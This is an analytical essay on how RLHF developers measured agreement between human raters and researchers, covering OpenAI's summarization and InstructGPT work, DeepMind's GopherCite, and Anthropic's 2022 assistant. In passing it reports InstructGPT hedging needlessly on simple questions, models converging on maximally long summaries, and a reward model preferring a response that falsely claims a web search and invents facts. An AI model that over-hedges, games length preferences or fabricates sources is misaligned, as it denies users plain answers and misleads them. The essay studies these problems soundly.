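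In the other two complete pairs of rates, from the training data and the final evaluations, the researcher–rater and rater–rater rates are all 72% or 73%. These rates are consistent with a shared standard if researchers would have agreed with each other 73% or 74% of the time on the same comparisons, as they did on the 1.3B model's pairs. If researchers would have agreed 80% of the time, the ratio falls to about 0.9, which still leaves little room for a difference in standards. The evidence for a shared standard is good, but the claim that raters matched researchers better than researchers matched each other depends on a four-point gap that is smaller than its margin of error.

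### The ceiling set by the researchers' inconsistency

A perfect rater would not match the researchers 100% of the time. Under the shared-target model, if researchers agree 73% of the time, each picks the better summary about 84% of the time. A rater who always picked the better summary would therefore match any one researcher on about 84% of comparisons. The general formula for this ceiling is (1 + √(2P − 1))/2, where P is the agreement rate between two researchers.

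| Two researchers agree | A flawless rater matches one researcher |
|---|---|
| 65% (hardest comparisons) | 77% |
| 73% (pairs from the 1.3B model) | 84% |
| 80% (easiest comparisons) | 89% |

A developer who pushed raters' agreement above this ceiling would be teaching them to reproduce the researchers' mistakes. The ceiling also depends on how hard the comparisons are, so a fixed pass mark such as 80% would be lenient on easy pairs and unreachable on hard ones.

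The researchers could get closer to the ceiling by combining several raters' choices. On the training data, a rater matched a researcher 72% of the time, the same rate at which two raters matched each other. Under the model's assumptions, each person is then right about 83% of the time. The majority of three raters is right when at least two of them are, which has a probability of 0.83³ + 3 × 0.83² × 0.17, or about 92%. That majority should match a researcher on about 78% of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues tried this where they had enough labels and found 77% agreement.

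Voting would have left agreement at 72% if all the raters' disagreements had come from pairs on which everyone guessed. The gain suggests that many of their errors were slips that another rater could correct. By the same calculation, five raters would reach about 81%, and no number of raters would exceed 83%. On the 1.3B model's pairs, groups of at least three raters matched the researchers 84 ± 3% of the time, which is already the ceiling for those pairs.

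The team still usually collected only one label per comparison, because it wanted as many comparisons as possible. This reduces accuracy less than it might seem to, since a reward model trained on thousands of single labels also averages out raters' occasional mistakes. The larger reward model matched the researchers' choices on 78 ± 4% of the 1.3B model's pairs, about as often as an individual rater did, even though it was trained on raters' labels.

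### Does discussion reveal a standard or create one?

The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. If most of their disagreements came from oversights, such as missing a detail in the post, discussion would correct them, and the 95% would show that the team already shared a standard before the discussion.

Some disagreements are harder to describe as oversights. In one post the researchers printed, a bride whose mother left when she was 14 dreads crying in front of her future mother-in-law while trying on dresses. Summary A says she has doubts about her bridal party and about trying on dresses, though she never quite expresses the latter. Summary B is accurate but mentions only that she may cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers had picked the case to show the conflict between accuracy and coverage, and rereading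 the post does not resolve it. Two researchers discussing it would probably agree on an answer, but their choice might depend on who argued more forcefully, and another pair might choose the other summary.

The developer could find out by having two separate groups of researchers discuss the same comparisons and counting how often their verdicts match. A test that takes less work would compare the verdicts with the choices of raters who had not heard the discussion. If discussion removes the researchers' noise and leaves a standard that the raters share, raters should match the settled verdicts about 83% of the time, against 72% or 73% for one researcher's labels. If discussion creates a new standard, the match rate should rise by less, or even fall. Stiennon and colleagues report neither match rate, so the 95% shows only that the researchers could reach agreement.

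### Removing weaker raters and watching for drift

Removing labels from the raters who agreed least with researchers did not improve the reward model. Removing labels that raters had marked with low confidence made it worse, so those labels were still useful for training, though less so than confident ones.

This makes sense if the weaker raters were mostly noisy. If the researchers are right 84% of the time, a rater who matches them 65% of the time still picks the better summary about 72% of the time, so removing that rater's labels loses information. The same would not be true of a rater who consistently applied a different standard.

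The result doesn't show that screening is useless. Everyone in the training data had passed the threshold at hiring, and the researchers had fired the worst performers, so there were probably few very poor raters left to remove. Reward model accuracy is also normally the share of raters' held-out choices that the model predicts correctly. If the dropped raters had unusual preferences and the test set included their choices, a model trained without them could agree more with the researchers and still score no better.

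The team also worried that raters' criteria would shift as new raters joined and existing ones gained experience. To check for this, it included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and those written by Reddit users in most batches, and tracked how often raters preferred each kind. A change in these rates would have suggested drift, but they stayed constant to within noise.

The test is easy to run and doesn't need researchers to label anything, but it can miss a lot. The supervised model went through several versions, so the share is strictly comparable only within each version. Raters could also become more tolerant of a habit that only the reinforcement-learning models had, and the test would not detect this because neither kind of summary in the test would contain the habit. The test also doesn't measure drift in the researchers' own standard, which might have changed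 over months of discussing difficult cases with raters.

### Preferences that raters and researchers shared

OpenAI's 2019 raters had rewarded summaries that copied the text, so Stiennon and colleagues measured how much each summary overlapped with its post. Given two summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, the 2020 raters chose the one that copied more 58 ± 1% of the time, and the researchers did so 62 ± 4% of the time. The raters no longer favoured copying more than the researchers did, at least on these pairs. The 6.7B model trained on the raters' choices copied slightly less than the supervised model of the same size (46% overlap against 49%), though the 1.3B model copied slightly more after training.

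The researchers were surprised that raters again preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the summary that came with it, scoring the openings 6.23 and the summaries 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The openings were about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher after an adjustment for length. The researchers then read a sample of 143 of these judgements, including 20 in which raters had scored the opening at least three points higher. In 13 of those 20, the summary omitted a key point, often because its writer had assumed that readers had seen the headline, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgements were reasonable.

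This also weakens part of the case against the 2019 raters, who had seemed to be taking a shortcut when they preferred copied text to professional news summaries. Some of those summaries were poor substitutes for the articles. However, the researchers concluded this after reading the raters' explanations, so their judgment is closer to the 95% figure from after discussion than to an independent label.

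Length is a clearer example of something the agreement rate cannot detect. On the 1.3B model's pairs, the researchers chose the longer summary 55 ± 4% of the time and the raters 54 ± 1%. Both groups had about the same slight preference, so it did not lower their agreement. But OpenAI reports that the models adapted to this preference and converged on the longest summaries allowed. The reward model also favored length more than the raters did. When one rater had improved a summary by shortening it, other raters preferred the improved version about three-quarters of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only about two-thirds of the time.

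The raters' preference for longer summaries may not have been a mistake, because a longer summary can cover more of the post and the researchers considered the balance between brevity and coverage a matter of choice. But it did affect the headline result that raters preferred the 6.7B model's summaries to those by Reddit users 70% of the time, which fell to about 65% after the researchers controlled for length.

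### How much credit the check deserves

The 2020 summaries were better than those from 2019. Chance-corrected agreement between researchers and raters on Reddit summaries also rose, from 0.17 or 0.28 in 2019, depending on which version of the figures is right, to between 0.46 and 0.54 in 2020. Part of this large rise may reflect easier comparisons, because the two studies used different models and rules for ties.

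The agreement check and the rater training were two of many changes. The team also moved from online to batch collection, asked raters to choose between two summaries instead of four, filtered out many unsuitable posts, adjusted the reinforcement-learning algorithm, and used models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, up from 774 million in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1 points. By that trend, moving from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters would add between five and six points, even with the same raters. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an open reproduction of the work, also found that summary quality rose with model size. Its models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

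The most impressive comparison in the 2020 results shows the value of training on people's choices in general. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3B model trained this way to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The same raters judged both models, so the gap doesn't show what careful rater training added. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) noted that the Reddit users' summaries are often poor, and that the 2020 project had not compared its method with supervised training on an equal number of good examples.

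To measure the effect of the check, a developer would have to train two reward models of the same size on the same number of labels, one with labels from raters who received the researchers' feedback and one with labels from raters who had only the written instructions. Researchers would then compare the resulting summaries without knowing which reward model was used for each. Stiennon and colleagues did not run this experiment. It would have been expensive, since their data had already taken thousands of hours of raters' time.

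Another study gives only a rough idea of how often annotators with less training might agree. In *MA-RLHF* (2024), annotators who used written criteria to compare summaries of Reddit posts agreed with each other 64% of the time, compared with 72% in OpenAI's training data. But the 64% comes from 50 comparisons, so its standard error is about seven points, and the two sets of summaries came from different models.

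### Reusing the procedure for books

OpenAI used a similar procedure, and many of the same raters, for its 2021 project on summarizing whole novels. Wu and colleagues changed the instructions so that raters judged how good a summary was for its length, and found that length then had little effect on their judgements. On the final book summaries, two raters agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model's summary was better. This is higher than the 2020 rates between raters, although the book raters had read the whole book and were comparing models of very different quality. The figure does not involve the researchers' labels, so it shows that the raters agreed with each other, but not whose standard they applied.

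Stiennon and colleagues called it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. For tasks on which people may disagree about the right behaviour, they wrote that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate "gold standard", and that developers should involve people from the affected groups in defining good behaviour and hire them as raters. Wu and colleagues repeated the warning in 2021. OpenAI later used agreement with its researchers as an entry test for raters of a general assistant, where such disagreements are much more common than over summaries.

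## InstructGPT and agreement with researchers as a hiring test

In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to follow users' instructions. It chose its raters partly by testing how often candidates made the same choices as its researchers. Many mediocre raters can pass a short test of this kind by luck, and OpenAI did not report how often the people it hired agreed with the researchers afterwards. It did report that raters who had passed the test agreed with each other less often than raters who had never taken it.

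### Four tests for about forty jobs

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) needed raters for a much wider range of tasks than summarization, which made up only about 4% of the requests in their data. Nearly half of the requests asked the model to write something, such as a story, and others asked for ideas, answers or conversation. Some touched on sensitive subjects. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. These contractors wrote example answers, ranked outputs for training and judged the finished models.

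Candidates went through four tests:

- They flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and outputs. Sensitive meant anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political text. The researchers had labelled the same set themselves and measured agreement.
- They ranked several outputs for the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
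- They wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that needed careful handling, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a team that covered many groups between them, but could not legally hire people by demographic criteria.

The researchers set "soft" cut-offs of 75% agreement on flagging and on comparisons, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized data.

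A 75% cut-off can mean very different things in the two agreement tests. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement on comparisons. The baseline for flagging depends on how much of the test set was sensitive, which Ouyang and colleagues do not report. If a quarter of it was, a candidate who flagged nothing would have scored 75%.

The tests also conflicted. The self-assessment was meant to find people who knew things about other groups that the researchers might not, while the flagging test marked candidates down for flagging anything the researchers had missed. A candidate who flagged an ethnic slur the researchers didn't recognize would have lost a point. In the terms of *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a test against the designers' own labels treats raters as an extension of the designers, which suits only part of what OpenAI wanted from its raters.

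### How luck affects a short test

Ouyang and colleagues do not give the number of items in any of the tests, although this number strongly affects how often a candidate passes by luck. Suppose a test has 40 two-way comparisons and a candidate must match the researchers on at least 30 of them. A candidate whose long-run match rate is 70% matches on 28 of the 40 on average, so two more lucky matches are enough to pass. The probability of exactly n matches is C(40, n) × 0.7ⁿ × 0.3⁴⁰⁻ⁿ, where C(40, n) is the number of ways to choose n comparisons out of 40. Adding these probabilities for n from 30 to 40 gives the candidate a 0.31 chance of passing.

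| Candidate's true match rate | Passes with 30 of 40 | Passes with 120 of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | under 1% |
| 70% | 31% | 10% |
| 75% | 58% | 54% |
| 80% | 84% | 95% |

A test four times as long is much better at distinguishing 70% agreement from 80%, but no test of practical length can separate people who are close to the pass mark.

OpenAI's test was probably less reliable than one with the same number of separate comparisons, because candidates ranked several outputs at once. Ranking five outputs produces ten comparisons, so 40 comparisons may come from only four prompts. A candidate who misunderstands one prompt gets several comparisons wrong. Ouyang and colleagues also found in training that comparisons from one ranking were strongly correlated, so they had to treat each ranking as a unit.

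A second test removes some of the candidates who passed the first by luck. If luck on the two tests is independent, a candidate with a true rate of 70% on both passes both 40-item tests about 10% of the time. But a candidate with a true rate of 80% on both fails at least one about 30% of the time.

Luck also makes the hired group look better than it is. Suppose 100 people apply, and 20 of them have a true match rate of 80%, 40 have 70% and 40 have 60%. About 30 pass the 40-item test: 17 from the best group, 12 from the middle and one from the weakest. More than four in ten of those hired have a true match rate below the 75% pass mark. The group's test scores average about 80%, but its true match rate averages about 75%. If the researchers tested the group again on new comparisons, its average score would drop by about five points even though nobody had become careless.

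Researchers can find the real agreement rate only by measuring it after hiring, as OpenAI did in 2020 by relabelling some of each rater's work. For InstructGPT, the researchers trained the raters, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room, but did not publish their agreement rate with the raters they hired.

The researchers might have struggled with the test themselves. If two of them agreed only as often as they did on the 2020 summaries, one taking a 40-item test graded against the other's labels would fail slightly more than half the time. The InstructGPT test items may have been easier, or the team may have settled the answers by discussion. Ouyang and colleagues do not say how they decided on the labels.

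### Screened and unscreened raters

The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI also hired a held-out group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called the rates quite high for such a complex task and compared them with the 73% agreement between researchers in 2020.

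If both groups had been aiming at the researchers' target, these figures would mean that screening had done harm, because under the shared-target formula a screened rater would pick the better output about 84% of the time and an unscreened one about 87%. The gap between the two groups is well outside the margins of error, so it needs explaining. The two rates may come from different comparisons, since the held-out raters did no training work. If the held-out raters mostly compared outputs from strong and weak models, their choices were easier. People alert to sensitive content may also weigh more considerations and so disagree more. Or the unscreened raters may have shared a simple habit, such as picking the longer answer.

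Agreement among raters can't settle any of this, because it puts only loose limits on how often raters match researchers. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and the unscreened raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. By the inequality in the first section, the chance-corrected agreement between the two groups must then lie between −0.50 and 0.50, so the raw match rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. A rate near 25% is far-fetched, because raters would have to consistently prefer what researchers reject, but 60% is quite possible.

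The held-out raters were more useful as judges of the finished models. They ranked the models much as the training raters did, and strongly preferred every InstructGPT model to GPT-3. InstructGPT had evidently learned more than the quirks of 40 people, which partly answers the worry from 2019, when the raters who had trained the summarizer also judged it. However, the comparison was easy. The training raters chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, a gap wide enough that people with quite different standards would pick the same winner.

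The researchers also divided the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time. An appendix swaps these figures, probably by mistake, since a model should do better on the raters it has learned from. The small drop in accuracy shows that the raters shared most of their preferences. But all five groups had passed the same tests and followed the same instructions. If they had shared a habit that the researchers disliked, the models would have predicted it just as well in the fifth group as in the other four.

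These results are also weak evidence of how well the raters handled sensitive content, which was the main reason for the screening. Only about 7% of the prompts in the reward model's training data contained any, so the screened raters could have been far better at recognizing it without much effect on overall preferences.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues listed the people whose preferences had shaped the model and did not claim to have aligned it with human values in general. The list began with the raters, who were mostly English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a university degree.

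The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were also "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they had written the raters' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. In the paper's limitations section, they added that they had chosen the contractors partly for their agreement with researchers. The researchers' views therefore reached the model through both the selection of raters and the guidance those raters received.

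OpenAI's customers also had influence, because they wrote most of the prompts used to train the reward model. Their interests may differ from those of the people who use their products. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants users to spend as long as possible on a platform. The customers were not representative either, since most were admitted from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees.

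The stated aim was for the model to do what the user intended, but raters and researchers had only the prompt to go on, so neither could be sure what that was. The raters also could not see where a customer would use the output. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that raters might misread a prompt, but a researcher can misread it in the same way, and a rater who shared that misreading would score higher on a test of agreement with researchers.

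InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions were partly responsible, because they told raters to reward "epistemic humility". If so, the raters were doing what the researchers had asked, and a high agreement rate would have been a sign that the problem was getting into the data.

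The budget also limited most comparisons to a single rater, so the team could not tell where raters disagreed and one model was therefore unlikely to suit them all. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that a model should follow the average preference in such cases. When a text affects a minority group in particular, they wrote, developers may want to give more weight to raters from that group. They had hired only 40 full-time raters so that they could stay in close contact with them, but they accepted that so few people could not represent everyone the model would affect.

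### Instructions that changed during the project

The researchers told raters labelling the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers "really care about". They had not done so in training because they would have had to decide when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later work. They also worried that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocent requests.

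As an exception, the final instructions told raters to prefer the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not meant for a high-stakes use such as medical advice or a loan application. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested that raters ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

The same rater could therefore make opposite choices on the same pair and be right both times. If a user asks for instructions that could hurt someone, the better output is the one that complies under the training rule and the one that declines under the evaluation rule. A researcher's label is a valid check only on raters working under the same rule. Ouyang and colleagues do not say which rule they used to label the rankings for the hiring test. A candidate who was good at putting the user first may have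 been less good at the final evaluation, and the 75% cut-off could not have revealed this.

The model was also evaluated by a different standard from the one its training rewarded. Its gains on truthfulness in the final evaluation are more impressive because nobody had told the training raters to put truthfulness first. But the researchers knew that the reward model scored answers by a different standard from theirs, and more accurate raters would not have removed that difference.

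### DeepMind's super raters

In the same year, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a stricter test for GopherCite, a model that answers questions and supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), raters saw two answers at a time. They judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation supported it, then chose the answer they preferred.

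The raters came from a crowdsourcing platform and had to live in the United Kingdom, speak English as a first language and have at least an undergraduate degree. To become a "super rater", a candidate had to match the researchers 85% of the time on each of the three judgements, not counting ties. In the first round, 100 candidates labelled the same 20 comparisons and 24 of them passed. After three more rounds, DeepMind had 113 super raters, who supplied all the training data.

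On 20 comparisons, 85% means 17 matches. A candidate with a true match rate of 75% would pass about 23% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would still fail about 13% of the time. If DeepMind had tested preferences alone, 100 candidates with a true rate of 75% would have produced about 23 passes, almost the same as the 24 it saw. The people who passed were probably better than the rest, since raters do differ and each had to pass on three judgements. The pass rate alone cannot show this, but a second test on new comparisons would have.

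The 85% mark would also have been impossible to meet on OpenAI's 2020 summaries, where even a flawless rater would have matched one researcher only about 84% of the time. It was more realistic for GopherCite because part of the task was narrower. Raters had to judge whether a quotation supported an answer, using only the text in front of them, and two careful people are more likely to agree about this than about which of two stories is better.

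A narrower question also leaves more out. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite could choose misleading evidence even from authoritative sources, and stressed that not every claim with supporting evidence is true. If a quotation is clear but wrong, a rater and a researcher who follow the instructions will both mark the answer as supported.

DeepMind took precautions in its evaluations. Several people judged each answer, and the majority decided. For two of the three sets of questions, the judges were new raters who had not been super raters. They had to get at least three of four easy practice examples right, which about 85% of them did, but they did not have to match the researchers 85% of the time. For the remaining set, factual questions that people had typed into Google, the super raters judged the model that their own choices had trained. GopherCite's best-known result, that 80%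 of its answers were of high quality, comes from this set. On a set of questions that called for longer explanations, the new raters judged 67% of the answers to be of high quality. Those questions were harder, so the gap does not show that the super raters were too generous, but the 67% figure is more independent.

### Mathematics, where a proof can settle a disagreement

OpenAI's 2023 work on mathematics had a better standard for its raters than a researcher's opinion. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compares two ways of training a reward model on solutions to competition-style problems. One uses only the final answer, which a computer can check, and the other uses human labels on every step of the solution. The conference version by Lightman et al. (2024) reports that step labels worked much better, and that a model trained with them solved 78% of a representative set of test problems.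 OpenAI released the 800,000 step labels it had collected.

A correct final answer does not show that the steps are right. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. If a rater accepts this step and a researcher rejects it, they can settle the disagreement by applying the same method to 16/65, which gives the wrong answer, 1/5. The rater could use the same example to correct a researcher who accepted the step. But a rater who disagrees with a researcher about which of two summaries of a Reddit post is better has no comparable way to show that the researcher is wrong.

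OpenAI gave every rater the same 30 screening questions and compared the answers with its own gold set. After hiring raters, OpenAI had them work in rounds and mixed some solutions with gold labels into each round for every rater to judge. The checks therefore stayed current as the model changed, unlike in 2019.

A high match rate in this project was good evidence that the raters were accurate, provided that the gold labels were correct, which anyone who knew enough mathematics could check. The same test may not work as well for a general assistant, because most of the requests in the InstructGPT data were for open-ended writing or ideas, where no proof can show that a response is correct.

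### Dropping raters who contradict themselves

All of these screens depend on the researchers' labels, but a developer can also screen without them by dropping raters whose own ratings are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a prompt.

They grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random selections of that person's ratings. They then simulated rating teams by drawing five people at a time and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Teams drawn only from the more consistent half of raters disagreed with teams drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and teams drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11.

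Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the 18.6% of verdicts that flipped to filtering out inconsistent raters, but judging by the counts, the effect seems smaller. The flips in the two comparisons add up to 28, which is about 18.6% of 150. If the dataset has 150 prompts, the percentage seems to combine both comparisons, and keeping only the consistent raters flipped about 11% of the verdicts. That is still a lot for a step that many developers would regard as routine data cleaning.

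The flips also followed a pattern. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so a developer who drops the other half gets a stricter dataset, even if that wasn't the intention. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers measured consistency. Within a theme such as crime, a person who gives 20 to a question about how locks work and 90 to a request for a burglary plan can look less consistent than someone who gives both 90, although the first person may be the more careful judge.

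Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model. They also warned that a consistent rater can still measure the wrong thing, for instance by always reading "harmful" in an unusual way. Age, politics, education and the other traits they examined explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have used a questionnaire about those traits to screen out inconsistent raters.

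OpenAI's hiring test may have shifted the InstructGPT data in a similar way, because it favoured people who flagged what the researchers found sensitive. To measure the shift, OpenAI could have asked some rejected candidates to label the same outputs as the people it hired, then counted how many majority verdicts changed.

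## Anthropic's 2022 assistant, 63% agreement and no filtering

While OpenAI was hiring raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, Anthropic trained an assistant on the choices of raters it had never tested for such agreement. It picked them for the quality of their writing and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When Anthropic's researchers later labelled some of the same comparisons, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. The published figures don't show why agreement was low, but they make it unlikely that careless raters were applying the same standard as a consistent team of researchers.

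### Choosing raters by their writing

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* through live conversations. A rater typed a message to the model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, picked one of two responses and continued the conversation from there. In the helpfulness task, raters asked for help with anything that involved text and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the "red-teaming" task, they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and picked the more harmful response. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

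Anthropic's raters judged responses to requests they had written themselves, so they knew what they had asked for. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged responses to other people's requests and had to guess what those people wanted. But Anthropic's raters were paid to think of requests, so they may have cared less about the responses than real users would.

The researchers began with workers in the United States who held a "Master" qualification on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They evaluated only the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced roughly 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They also hired people on Upwork after similarly light vetting, and banned a few workers whose data was very poor. The regular group was about 30 people, roughly half from each site, but the MTurk workers produced most of the data.

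Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses well. They could check writing quickly and intuitively, which made it easier to check than labels. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset with stricter validation.

Each of Anthropic's comparisons normally had a single label, from the person having the conversation, so raters did not vote on them. Any averaging happened inside the reward model, which learned from many similar comparisons at once. Averaging improves on individual judgments only if people's mistakes differ enough to cancel out. Only 20 people produced most of the data, and a habit that several of them shared would have survived the averaging.

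The researchers considered the usual checks, in which raters label examples that researchers have already labelled, but found them hard to apply to open-ended conversations. They tried asking raters to review each other's conversations and choices. Raters who discussed difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, because choosing between two responses became harder as the conversation became more sophisticated. Screening raters by agreement would have excluded some of the most interesting conversations.

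The researchers also considered using raters' performance as reviewers to predict how good their own conversations were, but this performance agreed poorly with the researchers' spot checks of those conversations. The two skills seem to have been only loosely related, which casts some doubt on the guess that good writers are good judges. But the researchers also distrusted the review scores, so the evidence is weak either way.

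### The check on 320 comparisons

After collecting the data, Bai and colleagues labelled about 320 comparisons from the test set, and their labels matched the raters' choices 63% of the time. The standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain most of the gap from OpenAI's 2020 figure of 77%. However, they suspected the sample was poor, because their reward model predicted raters' choices several points less accurately on it than on the full test set.

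If the sample was random, about 100 of the comparisons came from red-teaming, where raters had to pick the more harmful response. The overall rate doesn't show whether the researchers and raters disagreed about helpfulness, harmfulness or both. The researchers had also discarded every comparison on which a rater marked the weakest possible preference, and including those would probably have lowered the rate further.

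Bai and colleagues called the 63% agreement rate poor compared with OpenAI's work on summaries and InstructGPT. The comparison with summaries is reasonable, although judging a summary is a narrower task than judging a conversation on any topic. But OpenAI published no comparable rate for InstructGPT, only a pass mark for candidate raters and the rate at which raters agreed with each other.

Agreement between researchers and raters is easy to confuse with agreement among raters. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes Anthropic's 63%, which is a researcher–rater rate, as agreement among Anthropic's raters and contrasts it with a higher figure for agreement among OpenAI's. The comparison makes Anthropic's raters look less consistent with one another than anyone has shown them to be.

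### What noise alone would predict

Bai and colleagues don't discuss how often two researchers agreed with each other or how often two raters did, so nobody can calculate the noise-corrected agreement. We can still ask what those rates would have to be if the two groups shared a target and differed only through independent mistakes.

The 63% agreement between researchers and raters is 0.26 after correcting for chance. Suppose Anthropic's researchers agreed with each other as often as OpenAI's did in 2020, which was 73% of the time, or 0.46 after correction. The shared-target formula then gives a chance-corrected agreement between raters of 0.26² / 0.46, or about 0.15, which is a raw rate of only 57%.

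| If two researchers agree | Noise alone explains the 63% if two raters agree |
|---|---|
| 60% | 67% |
| 65% | 61% |
| 73% | 57% |
| 80% | 56% |

Raters who agree with each other 57% of the time do so only slightly more often than chance. If they actually agreed 72% of the time, as OpenAI's raters did on its 2020 training data, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, the noise-corrected agreement between the two groups would be 0.58. Under the assumptions used earlier, the groups would favour opposite responses on about a fifth of the comparisons.

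The reward model's accuracy is one clue to which case is closer to the truth. A model's match rate has the same ceiling as a flawless rater's, so if two raters agree 57% of the time, even a perfect model would match one of them on only about 69% of comparisons. A later version of Anthropic's reward model predicted 74% of raters' held-out choices in the earliest part of the data and 70% in the next part. Two raters must therefore have agreed at least 62% and 58% of the time on those parts. This minimum is probably lower for the 320 comparisons, because the model was less accurate on them, so 57% agreement there is still barely possible.

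### A model closer to the researchers than its raters were

The researchers also measured how often the reward model matched each group. Unsurprisingly, it matched the raters most often, since it had learned to predict their choices. But the largest version also matched the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, even though it hadn't learned from the researchers' choices.

Averaging can make a reward model agree with researchers more often than individual raters do. Suppose researchers pick the better response 84% of the time and raters 69% of the time, the rates implied by agreement rates of 73% and 57%. A rater and a researcher will then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.84 × 0.69 + 0.16 × 0.31, or about 63%, of the time. The reward model is trained on many thousands of raters' choices, so individual mistakes largely cancel out. If it picks the better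 response 75% of the time, it will match a researcher on about 67% of comparisons.

By the same arithmetic, though, that model should match a rater only about 60% of the time, because it can't predict a rater's random errors. The real model matched the raters more often than it matched the researchers. If both groups judged by the same standard, a model should match the more consistent group more often. So either the raters were more consistent than the researchers, or the model had learned preferences that the raters shared with each other but not with the researchers.

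If the raters were more consistent than the researchers and both groups had the same preferences, two researchers would agree with each other less than 63% of the time. This could have happened, since the researchers were judging responses to requests they had not written. But it would be surprising for a team whose labels served as the standard, and OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other much more often on summaries. It seems at least as likely that the raters and researchers had different preferences.

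The evidence for it is limited. With 320 comparisons, a small gap between two match rates could be due to chance. The same few people also probably wrote most of the conversations in both the training and test data, so the model may have learned to recognize individuals. If one of them always asked for recipes and liked long answers, the model could predict that person's choices without learning anything about raters in general.

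### Tests that researchers wrote themselves

The reward model did much better on a set of comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written for an earlier project. Each was a conversation that ended with two possible responses, which the researchers had ranked by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model's ranking matched the researchers' 86% of the time. People who took the same test in a study for Google's Pathways language model averaged 75%.

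The 86% can fit with the poor agreement on ordinary comparisons because the researchers wrote these pairs to illustrate a difference in quality, while the two responses in a normal conversation often came from the same model and could be about equally good. The result suggests that the raters had taught the model most of what the researchers wanted in clear cases. Bai and colleagues took it as confirmation that the raters' data had taught "the desired lessons". It is much weaker evidence about close calls, which are more common in training.

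The model was also confidently wrong in three cases, all of them failures of honesty. In each, the researchers had preferred a response that admitted ignorance to one that sounded thorough but contained misleading information. In the worst case, a user asks for help understanding US presidential elections. The response the researchers preferred says that it doesn't know and suggests using Google. The other claims to have searched the web, explains the Electoral College fluently and gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The model strongly preferred the second response.

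People wrote both responses, so the pair was unlike anything in the model's training data, which may explain some of the error. But the raters showed a similar weakness on ordinary comparisons, often preferring responses with broken links, which Bai and colleagues described as "probably one of the simplest possible 'lies' to debunk."

The basic instructions told raters that lying isn't helpful, and a more detailed page for the helpfulness task warned that the assistant had no internet access and would often make up websites. That page also asked raters to check facts, though the researchers did not expect them to do much of this. MTurk paid by the task, which may have discouraged fact-checking, since a worker who stopped to open a link earned less per hour.

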